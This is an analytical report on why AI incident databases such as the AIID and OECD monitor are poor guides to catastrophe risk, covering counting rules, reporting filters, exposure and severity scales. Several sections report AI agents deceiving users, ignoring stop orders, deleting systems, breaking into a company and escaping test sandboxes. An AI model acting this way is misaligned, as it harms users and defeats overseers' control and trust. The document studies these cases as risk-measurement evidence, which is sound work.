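Even when everyone agrees that an event belongs in a database, the number of entries it should have may be unclear. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned. The AIID has one entry for the whole scandal, but it could have one for every family. The scandal also has no clear start, because it is uncertain when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and no clear end, because the damage to families continued.

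Entries about a single product can differ just as much. One AIID entry is about a Tesla that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, and another is about a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, but each adds one to the count. Some entries have no identifiable victim, such as one about YouTube recommending more videos alleging election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues treat this as possible harm to society, since it is unclear whether any one viewer was worse off.

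A widely used product can also fail in the same way many times. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a hypothetical facial recognition system at a checkpoint that misidentifies one person after another. Editors could not write up every case, so they would record the later ones as variants of the first. Generative AI makes this problem far worse. In January 2026, Booth's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* cited an estimate that the chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. If each image were counted as an incident, Grok would have produced as many incidents as the whole AIID contains in about fifteen minutes.

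The editors therefore decide how large the count is. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, they may open a new incident instead of a variant when a variant would hide important differences, and they may list both a disinformation campaign and a single episode within it. The rules also change over time. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* describes the database's criteria as adaptive, and the editors proposed a separate category for issues only after two years of operation. The OECD switched to language models in November 2024 and has been relabelling its older entries since. Such changes may explain part of a rise in the count from one year to the next.

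Duplicates are another problem. The OECD's software compares each new event with the ten most similar existing entries, but articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry. A story that stays in the news for weeks may therefore count several times. The theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance led to two entries dated 30 October 2026. One describes thieves who used AI to find weaknesses and launder the money. The other describes a theft in which AI played no part, and was included because Musk commented on it. Anyone who combines databases must also find the events they share, which often have different titles and dates.

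These choices directly affect *r*, the yearly number of near misses. The AIID has recently grown by very roughly 500 entries a year, while the OECD's figures imply 3,650 to 11,000. If an analyst treated every entry as a near miss with a one in 100,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the annual risk would be about 0.5% using the AIID and between 4% and 10% using the OECD's figures. Both databases cover the same world, and neither result would measure how dangerous it is.

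### What the entries are about

According to MIT, people intentionally caused about half of the incidents in the AIID. The largest category is harm by malicious actors, mostly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, followed by failures and limitations of the AI systems themselves. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents, and the most common purpose across all incidents is making deepfake videos. Booth reports that autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the most common systems before 2023, and that deepfake video has since outnumbered all three combined.

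These proportions come from a language model. MIT finds that the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, and recommends treating the patterns as indicative. The AI Incident Database also acknowledges that some of the underlying entries do not meet the definition used by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which requires a direct link between an AI system's behaviour and harm that someone experienced.

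Between 2021 and 2025, the share of incidents that MIT attributes to a lack of capability or robustness fell, while the share that people caused on purpose rose every year. The number of failures may still have risen. If 100 out of 200 incidents were failures in one year, and 150 out of 600 in a later year, the share would have halved while the number rose by half. Even a real decline in failures, such as cars not seeing cyclists, would not be very reassuring about catastrophe, because AI can also be dangerous when it works well, as with a convincing deepfake. Most of the feared catastrophes involve AI systems that are very good at what they do.

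Only about 2% of the entries, or a few dozen, concern events before a system's release, partly because the database excludes test failures and partly because outsiders seldom learn what happens inside a company. But a developer may first see dangerous behaviour in a model it has not released, so the database has few entries from the stage when some of the most relevant events would occur.

### How many could be near misses for a catastrophe?

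An incident is a near miss for a catastrophe only if it went some way along a path to global harm. The half of the AIID that involves fake images, voices and video contains almost no such incidents. The typical case is fraud, and although a deepfake scam can ruin a family, no further safeguard failure would have turned it into a threat to humanity. A forged video of a president during a nuclear crisis might be an exception.

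Much of the other half is just as remote from catastrophe. In September 2026 the AIID's front page showed five entries. Two were about police officers who used licence-plate readers to track women, and one was about a man accused of making sexual images of a former neighbour. The fourth was about a medical transcription tool that added a false claim of drug use to a patient's record. The fifth, by far the worst, was about a man who used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack that seriously injured three children, but he didn't need AI to carry it out, and it could only have harmed people within his reach.

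The entries most likely to be near misses are large cyberattacks that use AI, such as one that Anthropic intercepted in 2025, and cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions, as several did in 2026. Judging by the most common categories in the record, these are probably a few percent of the entries at most, and an analyst would have to pick them out by hand. As Sidhu and colleagues point out, mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but no such system is widely used for AI.

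It would then be hard to give each candidate its own probability of escalating, as reactor analysts do, because the entries contain too little detail about safeguards. A typical AIID description is about 500 characters long, and Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. Paeth and colleagues write that some of the missing information no longer exists, because nobody kept the logs or the system has changed.

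If one entry in fifty were a genuine candidate, the AIID would contain about 34. Someone who correctly estimated the average danger of those 34, but applied that average to all 1,697 entries, would overstate the total risk fifty-fold.

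## Reporting bias and unknown exposure

Even if someone picked out the 34 genuine candidates perfectly, the list would contain only the near misses that people noticed and reported. The recorded count is exposure multiplied by the rate of events per unit of exposure and the probability that an event is reported. The table uses invented numbers for a chatbot to show how the count can triple while each conversation becomes safer.

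| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 400 million | ×4 |
| Harms per million conversations | 10 | 5 | ×0.5 |
| Actual harms | 1,000 | 2,000 | ×2 |
| Share recorded | 2% | 3% | ×1.5 |
| Recorded harms | 20 | 60 | ×3 |

Each conversation is half as dangerous as before, but total harm has doubled because people use the chatbot four times as much. Someone who sees only the bottom row might wrongly conclude that each conversation has become three times as dangerous, since that would also produce the rise from 20 to 60 if use and reporting stayed constant.

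Harm per conversation matters to someone deciding whether to use a chatbot, but the probability of catastrophe depends on the total number of harmful events. If use grows faster than the rate of harm falls, the risk of catastrophe doesn't fall.

### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass to appear in a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. If half of the events that reached each filter passed it, only one in 64 would appear in the database.

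Incident records omit harm that nobody notices, such as when a credit-scoring model unfairly penalises people in certain postcodes. They also omit actions that an AI agent successfully hides, so the records probably contain more clumsy deceptions than skilled ones.

Incident records miss harms that people notice but don't connect to AI. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes an AI coding tool at Amazon's cloud business that decided to delete and rebuild a software environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. The outage would have looked like any other to customers.

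Recording removes events that leave no lasting trace, for example because a company deletes its logs before anyone asks for them.

Incident records miss events that companies don't disclose. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator. Of the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after the event, the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2%. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk, before or after the event, for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information, partly because securities law requires companies to disclose only what matters to investors. The study started from incidents that were already public, so it can't show how many remain secret. Developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share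 some information about threats and vulnerabilities privately, but it is unclear how they use the agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

Some public events are never captured in a database. The AIID depends on a small group of volunteers. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors sent in 84% of its submissions. Most of them submit articles they happen to read, so the number of recorded incidents could drop if a few of them lost interest.

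A database's scope excludes events that don't fit its definition, such as most safety tests. The scope can also be too broad, as in the OECD's monitor, which includes announcements and warnings.

No single reporting probability applies to all events, because some are more likely than others to pass the filters. A fatal driverless-car crash in the United States passes all six easily, since police, regulators and journalists all investigate. The credit-scoring model might fail every one, especially in a country where few people publish in English.

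Some industries have estimates of their reporting probability. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft are reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration. One central system supplies most of the reports, and at least ten others fill in gaps. Using the 91% rate, an analyst with 9,100 reports can infer that there were about 10,000 strikes.

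Epidemiologists who don't know the reporting probability sometimes estimate it from two independent lists. If one list has 100 cases, another has 80, and 40 appear on both, then the first list includes half of the cases on the second. If it also includes half of all cases, there were about 200 in total. This method would work badly for AI, because the AIID and the OECD's monitor depend on much the same news coverage. An event that no journalist wrote about is usually missing from both, so the overlap mainly measures how well the databases cover the news.

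### Tens of thousands of episodes

In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which advanced models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The article, Mills (2026), *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, relies on unnamed sources. The models had bypassed safeguards, hijacked websites, tried to avoid monitoring and escaped from sandboxes (closed environments for testing software). Many of the incidents had not become public. By comparison, the AIID had fewer than 1,700 entries for AI of every kind.

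The two numbers count different things, so their ratio is not a reporting probability. The tens of thousands include both failed and successful attempts, and some come from tests in which the companies deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm. Much of the gap comes from the AIID's scope rather than from secrecy, because its rules would exclude many of these cases even if the companies published everything.

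The number also depends on how much the companies test. According to Mills, they carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If 5% of 400,000 runs contained problematic behaviour, a company would find 20,000 episodes. If it doubled its testing, it would find 40,000 without any change in its models.

Still, developers clearly hold far more evidence about misbehaving agents than the public does. If one in a thousand of 30,000 episodes were a near miss for a catastrophe, there would be 30 near misses, about as many as the 34 hypothetical candidates in the whole AIID. Nobody outside the companies can check whether the true share is one in a hundred or one in a million.

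### What the law requires

Laws could raise the reporting probability, as they did for reactors. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. It will also require companies that provide or deploy "high-risk" systems to report such incidents to national authorities, but the EU has postponed its rules for these systems to December 2027 at the earliest. An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. Mengesha and colleagues object that this definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

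California's SB 53 requires only a handful of developers to report security breaches, loss of control and catastrophic harm, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That threshold is far below a global catastrophe but far above almost everything in the public databases. New York's RAISE Act will require reports of similar events from 2027, within 72 hours according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. None of the three laws requires companies to tell the public. Wei and Heim also count China's 2023 rules, which require generative AI providers to report illegal content to the government.

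These laws leave out most of the events that a count of near misses would need. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends extending the laws to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, California officials said the intrusion did not meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share lessons routinely. GovAI says the public has learned about recent incidents from independent researchers and from voluntary statements by AI companies, victims and government testers.

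A high reporting threshold can make a record useless for estimating frequency even if every company obeys the law. American nuclear plants filed 165 reports in 2024 because reactor operators must report faults that fall far short of core damage. If they had to report only accidents that killed someone, there would be almost nothing to count. An AI law with a threshold of 50 deaths might likewise produce no reports for years, and their absence would be poor evidence of how often AI systems come close to disaster.

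Penalties also affect what people report. Wei and Heim examined nine industries and found that reporting systems rarely both punish companies and help them learn, because the threat of a fine discourages voluntary reports. The Federal Aviation Administration has at least eight separate voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, such as pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. GovAI recommends trial arrangements that protect AI companies when they report early and candidly. It also recommends rules on which data developers must preserve and better ways to trace an agent's actions to its source.

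If governments adopt these proposals, the number of recorded incidents will jump as soon as the rules take effect. An analyst would have to treat the records before and after that date as two separate series.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues show how to estimate harm and exposure separately when reporting is poor. Their main example is conversations in which American users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these conversations in 2024 and 2025 the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They count either response as a harm, whether or not anyone was injured.

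The first step was to look for a minimum figure in the databases. A language model searched the AIID and found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, so it counted two harms. For 2025 it found 12 matching entries and estimated that they contained between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Taken literally, these figures mean that harm increased at least 5,000-fold in a year.

Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that did not describe single events. One was about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other was an assessment of chatbot characters that appeared designed to promote harm. Of the remaining ten entries, six were about individual people, three were about safety tests, and one was a warning from the American Psychological Association. The OECD's monitor had 77 matches for 2025, but only three separate cases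 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated exposure from several public figures. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025, of whom about 18% were in the United States. They scaled this up to include other chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, which fell from roughly 75% to 60%. This gave 34 million weekly American chatbot users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to all chatbots gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

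OpenAI had also published figures on how well its models responded to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. From these, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's default model gave bad responses in such conversations 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They assumed the same rates for other chatbots.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
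| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | ×3 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | ×0.55 |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | ×1.7 |

As in the invented example, the number of AIID entries about individuals tripled, from two to six, while harm per conversation fell by almost half. But numbers this small could also triple by chance.

The totals in the table are probably too high. OpenAI's figures come from deliberately challenging conversations, and a model that fails 60% of those may do much better in ordinary ones. The trend is more reliable, but it depends on applying OpenAI's improvement to every other chatbot. If the others had 40% of the conversations and did not improve, the share of bad responses in 2025 would be about 44% instead of 33%, which is still a fall. The conclusion would fail if other chatbots became much worse, or if many conversations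 moved to worse chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues mention character platforms, which are popular with teenagers and designed to agree with their users.

In simulations that allow each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, they find a 59% chance that use rose while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% chance that both rose. In the other 32% of simulations, at least one trend was too small to classify.

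### Scheming reports on X

News-based databases are especially poor at recording agents that disobey or deceive their users, because most such events are technical and hurt nobody. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, instead searched for these events in posts on X. They defined scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the developers or users want. They also counted behaviour that was only covert or only misaligned, and called the whole group "scheming-related".

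The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, contained words suggesting scheming or a shocked reaction, and included either an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them, which left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read the text and screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence that was more plausibly explained by scheming-related behaviour than by an ordinary error. In total, 895 posts scored at least 5, most of them only just, and they described 698 separate incidents.

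The AI Incident Database (AIID) had recorded only a small fraction of the 698 incidents. In one incident, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages and ignored repeated orders to stop. In another, Claude wrote itself a message approving a website's release, released the site, and then claimed the user had written the message.

The monthly number of incidents with good evidence rose from 65 to 319, or 4.9-fold. To check whether people were simply talking more about the subject, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this with the number of posts that passed the first model, which rose 1.7-fold. Posts with a negative reaction to AI in general rose 1.3-fold. Growing discussion alone would not explain the much faster rise in incidents.

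The researchers tested their scoring on 52 posts. Two human experts agreed with each other at 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and the model agreed with the experts' consensus at 0.77. This is good agreement, but a test on 52 chosen posts can't measure how often the model makes a rare mistake. Only 895 of the 183,420 posts, about one in 200, scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly gave a score that high to one irrelevant post in a thousand, about 180 of the 895 would be false alarms.

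Errors of that kind would distort the total more than the trend. If the error rate stayed constant, false alarms would have grown only 1.7-fold, in line with the posts, so genuine incidents would have grown more than 4.9-fold. Some screenshots may be fake, but that would explain the trend only if the share of convincing fakes had risen sharply.

A larger problem is that the study doesn't measure exposure. Several new agents came out during those five months, including the open-source OpenClaw in November 2025. If the number of agent runs grew fivefold, people had five times as many chances to see an agent misbehave, which could explain the whole increase without any change in how the agents behave. People may also have become more likely to post striking screenshots of misbehavior. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations from a growing tendency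 to scheme.

The study also covers only one platform, whose users include many technology professionals. Programmers who see an agent misbehave at work may be unable to post the transcript because it is confidential. The true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than 698, but no one can tell from the data whether it is ten or ten thousand times higher.

### An insurer's index

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares incidents with usage across the whole industry. Between 2023 and 2025, its incident index roughly doubled each year while its usage index grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% over the two years.

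The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which carried out this analysis. The other authors come from insurers such as QBE and Generali, the insurance broker Aon, universities, research organisations, and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. The report argues that insurers can profitably cover AI agents, so the company has an interest in evidence that the technology is becoming more reliable. However, the report openly discusses the weaknesses of the index and warns that the worst incidents are becoming more costly.

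The incident index combines entries in the AIID, lawsuits, OpenAI's content moderation reports and Anthropic's records, mainly of banned accounts. It includes both harms that occurred and harms that a company prevented. The usage index combines numbers of users, messages, units of text processed and business spending. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio of the incident index to the usage index without each data series in turn, and then without each pair. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception left out both the AIID and the lawsuits, and Trout and colleagues attribute it to gaps in the companies' data for 2023.

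This test shows that the result doesn't depend on one unusual series, but it can't correct a bias that several series share. Journalists may lose interest in chatbot mistakes as they become familiar, and lawyers are unlikely to sue over every one. If an incident in 2025 was a fifth as likely to enter the record as one in 2023, the entire decline would disappear. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting outweighs the effect of greater media attention.

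The estimated incident rate also depends on the choice of denominator. Business spending on AI models grew 25-fold in two years while AIID incidents roughly doubled, so incidents per dollar fell by 91%. But a dollar spent on summarising documents may create few opportunities for the kinds of harm that reach the news. The best-matched comparison uses two figures from OpenAI. Between 2024 and 2025, its moderation reports grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so reports per message fell by only about 12%. This change is also hard to interpret, because a company that improves its monitoring will find more violations.

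The direction of the index may well be right, since models have improved on many reliability tests. But the total number of recorded incidents rose almost fourfold, and the estimated probability of a catastrophe depends on that total.

### Rates with a known denominator

The data on driverless cars are much better. Since 2021, US companies have had to report crashes that involve automated driving systems and meet federal criteria. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 such crashes involving injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to 5.4, even though the number of crashes almost doubled.

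The mileage for 2025 is partly an extrapolation that depends on the share of the industry's driving done by Waymo, the largest operator. The two available estimates of that share are 49% and 68%, and Mengesha and colleagues used the average. The crash rate in 2025 would be about 4.4 per million miles with 49% and about 7.5 with 68%. Both are below the rate for 2024, so the rate fell under either estimate.

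Laboratory tests have an even clearer denominator, because the testers know how many times they ran the model. Mills reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of adversarial tests. The model could not complete the tasks in these tests without escaping, and the figure counts all attempts, including any that failed.

InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026) describes an audit in which Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude models had reached the public internet. That is about four runs in 100,000, or roughly 1/350 of the 1.5% rate. The two rates are compatible because the 1.5% measures attempts in situations that invite them, while the audit measures actual breaches in a large collection of security tests.

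The audit also shows that the total number of runs, even when known, may be the wrong denominator. InfoQ attributes the breaches partly to errors in the network settings that left a route to the internet open. If only 1,000 of the 141,006 runs had such a route, the rate among runs where a breach was possible would be six in a thousand, compared with four in 100,000 across all runs. An analyst who wants to predict what happens the next time someone misconfigures a network needs the higher rate.

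A laboratory rate can help to estimate the number of events in real use if the analyst also knows how often the test situation arises there:

**escape attempts in use = agent runs × share of runs that invite escape × chance of an attempt in such a run**

The tests provide an estimate of the last term. Suppose agents carry out 100 million runs a year, and one in 10,000 presents a task they can't complete without breaking out. If they try to break out in 1.5% of those runs, there would be 150 attempts a year. If one run in 100 presented such a task, there would be 15,000. Developers could measure the share of such runs from their own logs, but outsiders cannot. The chance of an attempt may also differ between tests and real use, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

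### When a trend can survive bad reporting

An analyst can sometimes recover a trend without knowing the reporting probability. Because the recorded count is a product of three terms, its growth from one year to the next is also a product:

**growth in recorded events = growth in exposure × growth in the rate × growth in the reporting probability**

If a database records 2% of events in both years, the last term is 1, just as it would be if the database recorded 50% in both. An analyst needs to know the reporting probability to estimate the level, but can estimate the trend as long as that probability stays roughly constant or changes by a known amount. If the growth in exposure is also known, the analyst can find the change in the rate.

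We can test a trend by calculating how much reporting would have to change to produce it alone. For driverless cars, the probability that a crash is reported would have had to fall by about 42% in one year to create the apparent improvement. That is unlikely when reporting is compulsory, so the trend is probably real. For the insurance index, the reporting probability would have had to fall by 80% over two years, which is believable for a record based largely on news and lawsuits. The rise in incidents reported in posts on X is too large to be chance, but without the number of agent runs we can't tell whether agents have become more likely to scheme.

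A sparse record can fail to show even the trend. Abraham and colleagues compared driverless-car incidents in the AIID with the collision reports that California requires from every company testing these cars on public roads. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AIID had at most four incidents a month, while California's record had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two was 0.12, where 1 means they rose and fell together perfectly and 0 means they were unrelated. News reports often appear late, but shifting one series by up to six months never raised the correlation above 0.20.

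Abraham and colleagues also used each record separately to classify every month into one of six phases, such as rapid expansion or a stable high level of incidents. The two classifications agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The comparison is slightly biased against the AIID because its entries included some crashes outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision. Still, the news-based record was almost no help in telling when collisions were becoming more frequent, even though driverless cars receive a great deal of press coverage. Most of the behaviour that might lead to a catastrophe gets much less coverage.

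The problem is worse when people cause harm on purpose. Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure data breaches at large financial companies caused by cyberattacks that used AI, but concluded that they could not classify the trend. The telecoms company Verizon publishes one of the largest collections of breach records. Its count for large financial companies fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while its count for the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues think the fall mostly reflects noise and changes in who supplied data to Verizon. No source separates the attacks that used AI from the rest. Attackers don't disclose how many attempts they make, and most failed attempts go unreported, so both the exposure and the reporting probability remain unknown.

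## Severity scales and extrapolation to catastrophe

Even a complete record of AI incidents, with known exposure, would consist almost entirely of events far smaller than a global catastrophe. Analysts can try to estimate the frequency of larger events by measuring how quickly events become rarer as they get larger, then extending that pattern to sizes nobody has observed. Seismologists estimate the frequency of large earthquakes this way, even for regions that have recorded only small ones. This method doesn't require the escalation probability q, because the analyst counts events by size instead of judging how close each one came to something worse.

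### Levels and amounts

Extrapolating from small events to catastrophes works only if the severity scale measures both in the same units, such as deaths or dollars. Many scales instead sort events into levels, which rank events without showing how much worse one level is than the next. Suppose a record has 100 events at level 1, ten at level 2 and one at level 3. If each level stands for ten times as much damage as the one below, events become ten times rarer with every tenfold increase in damage. But if each level stands for a hundred times as much, they become only about three times rarer, and huge events are far more common than in the first case. An analyst who has only the number of events at each level can't tell which case is true.

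The International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) has this problem even though nuclear power is closely regulated. It has seven levels: 1 to 3 are incidents, and 4 to 7 are accidents. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compared the levels with each event's cost and the radiation it released, and found that they matched neither. To match its cost, the 2011 Fukushima disaster would need a level between 10 and 11. Because the scale stops at 7, Fukushima has the same rating as Chernobyl, and an accident a thousand times worse would also be rated 7.

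### What the AI scales rate

There are several severity scales for AI incidents, but none is agreed on. The OECD defines its three categories of actual harm and two of potential harm in words rather than numbers.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* is more detailed. A language model rates every entry in the AI Incident Database for 13 types of harm, such as physical harm, financial loss and damage to privacy, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten of the types come from *Adding structure to AI Harm*, a framework by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that left severity for a future version. The lowest level includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so the number of negligible ratings can't be used as a count of small harms. Each rating also covers a single incident, which leaves out harm that builds up over many events, such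 as job losses.

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains that the levels measure relative severity within each type of harm and are not equivalent across types. A severe loss of privacy and a severe physical injury therefore can't go on the same curve. Early spot checks suggested that the model's rating differed from a person's by one or two levels in about 20% of incidents, more often for harms that depend on wording than for those that depend on numbers.

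Errors of this size matter most at the top of the scale, where there are few real events. Suppose a record contains 1,000 minor incidents and two severe ones. If the model rates 1% of the minor incidents two levels too high, making them severe, the record will show 12 severe incidents, six times the real number.

Some scales combine actual harm with harm that nearly happened. Under an earlier set of levels in the AI Incident Database, "severe" covered events that gravely injured or killed a small number of people, or almost did, so a car that killed a pedestrian could receive the same rating as one that just missed. The editors rated only six incidents as severe and couldn't agree on a level for another 16.

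*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, and treats actual harm separately from potential harm. An incident can qualify if it causes harm of at least level 4 of 5 in one of MIT's categories and that harm spreads across borders. Three kinds of event qualify immediately, even if no one has yet been harmed: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and a developer's loss of control. A near miss that reveals a danger to other systems leads to an alert.

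Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases. In one, security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at 2 to 3 and the potential harm at 4 to 5. An analyst could plot either rating, but a curve that used actual harm for some events and potential harm for others would have no clear meaning.

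Two other cases, the sexualised images made with Grok and psychological harm from chatbots, scored 3 in several categories but did not reach 4 in any when judged against numerical descriptions. The researchers thought both deserved an international response, but the scale has no rule for adding up different kinds of harm. Writing such a rule would mean deciding, for example, how many cases of severe distress are as bad as one death, which the researchers acknowledge is a value judgment.

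Loss of control is even harder to measure. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, list it among the areas with the weakest definitions. An AI agent that escapes from its operator for an hour and damages nothing would score zero on a scale of deaths or dollars, but its escape may be better evidence about catastrophe than a fatal car crash. Researchers could instead measure how long the agent was loose, how many computers it reached, or how much work it took to stop it. Nobody has shown that a curve fitted to any of these measures can be extrapolated to permanent loss of control.

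The table compares the scales, including the scores from the scheming study.

| Scale | What it rates | Levels | Main obstacle to extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| INES | Actual events at nuclear sites | 7 | Levels don't match costs, and the top one is open-ended |
| OECD | Actual and potential harm, separately | 3 and 2 | No amounts |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Actual harm | 5 for each of 13 types | No common unit across types |
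| Gomez and colleagues | Actual harm, with separate rules for danger | MIT's 5, with a threshold at 4 | Designed to trigger a response |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Strength of evidence mixed with seriousness | 0 to 9 | The score is not an amount of harm |

Mengesha and colleagues come closest to providing the data needed for extrapolation, because they estimate a range for the number of harms in each database entry instead of assigning it a severity level. But people disagree even about which entries to include. When pairs of human raters decided which entries matched a question about injuries from driverless cars, their agreement averaged 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. For a question about chatbots, it averaged 0.68. The published test covers only these matches, not the estimated numbers of harms, which may well be less reliable. Of 44 AI risk and safety professionals surveyed,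 41 rated the need for better ways to estimate severity at least four out of five.

### The scheming scores

In their study of posts on X, Shaffer Shane and colleagues scored 698 incidents on a scale of 0 to 9. The scores below could tempt readers to extrapolate.

| Score | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 516 | 152 | 29 | 1 | 0 |

The counts fall steeply as severity rises, much as the number of earthquakes falls with magnitude. Suppose the scale were extended so that a catastrophe scored 12, and the counts were used to estimate how often one would occur. Between scores of 5 and 7, the number of incidents falls by a factor of about 4.2 per point. If that continued, there would be a 12 about every 19 years. Including the only incident that scored 8 raises the average factor to about 8 per point, which would mean a 12 only every 1,700 years.

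A larger sample would not fix the calculation, because the score mainly rates how strong and credible the evidence is that an AI system schemed or did something related, not how much harm resulted. A report scores 5 if the evidence is clear but partial, if the behaviour is minor, or if there are doubts about credibility. A 6 requires strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity. Scores of 7 and above also require more serious behaviour. An incident can therefore fall short of a high score because it was trivial or because it was poorly documented.

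In the one incident that scored 8, an AI agent wrote and published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its proposed change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. Another agent transferred cryptocurrency tokens worth about $270,000 to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that, and the token's price fell by 60%. This second case involved a much larger financial loss but was weaker evidence of scheming, since the agent may simply have been easy to manipulate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that the most harmful incidents they found were also hard to attribute to scheming.

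The researchers' instructions also contribute to the steep fall. They told the model to choose the lower score when in doubt and to treat a 9 as extremely rare. If they had told it to be generous, the counts would have fallen more slowly, even if AI agents behaved the same way. Shaffer Shane and colleagues intended the scores only for deciding which incidents to investigate first. They also had the model score harm separately. Those scores would be a better starting point, but they would still need to be converted into amounts of harm.

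### Heavy tails

With a real amount such as deaths, the calculation is simple. Many kinds of disaster roughly follow a power law, in which every tenfold increase in size makes events rarer by the same factor. If N events a year kill at least one person, then

**events per year with at least x deaths = N × x⁻ᵃ**

The exponent a determines how quickly large events become rare, and a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. Suppose that 1,000 AI incidents a year killed at least one person. The table shows how often an incident would kill at least a million people.

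| Exponent a | A tenfold larger event is rarer by | Events per year with a million deaths | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times | 0.06 | 16 years |
| 1 | 10 times | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 0.000001 | 1 million years |

All three worlds have the same number of fatal incidents, yet the risk of a million deaths is about 63,000 times as high in the first as in the last. Doubling the number of incidents, N, would only double the risk, so the number of incidents matters much less than the exponent.

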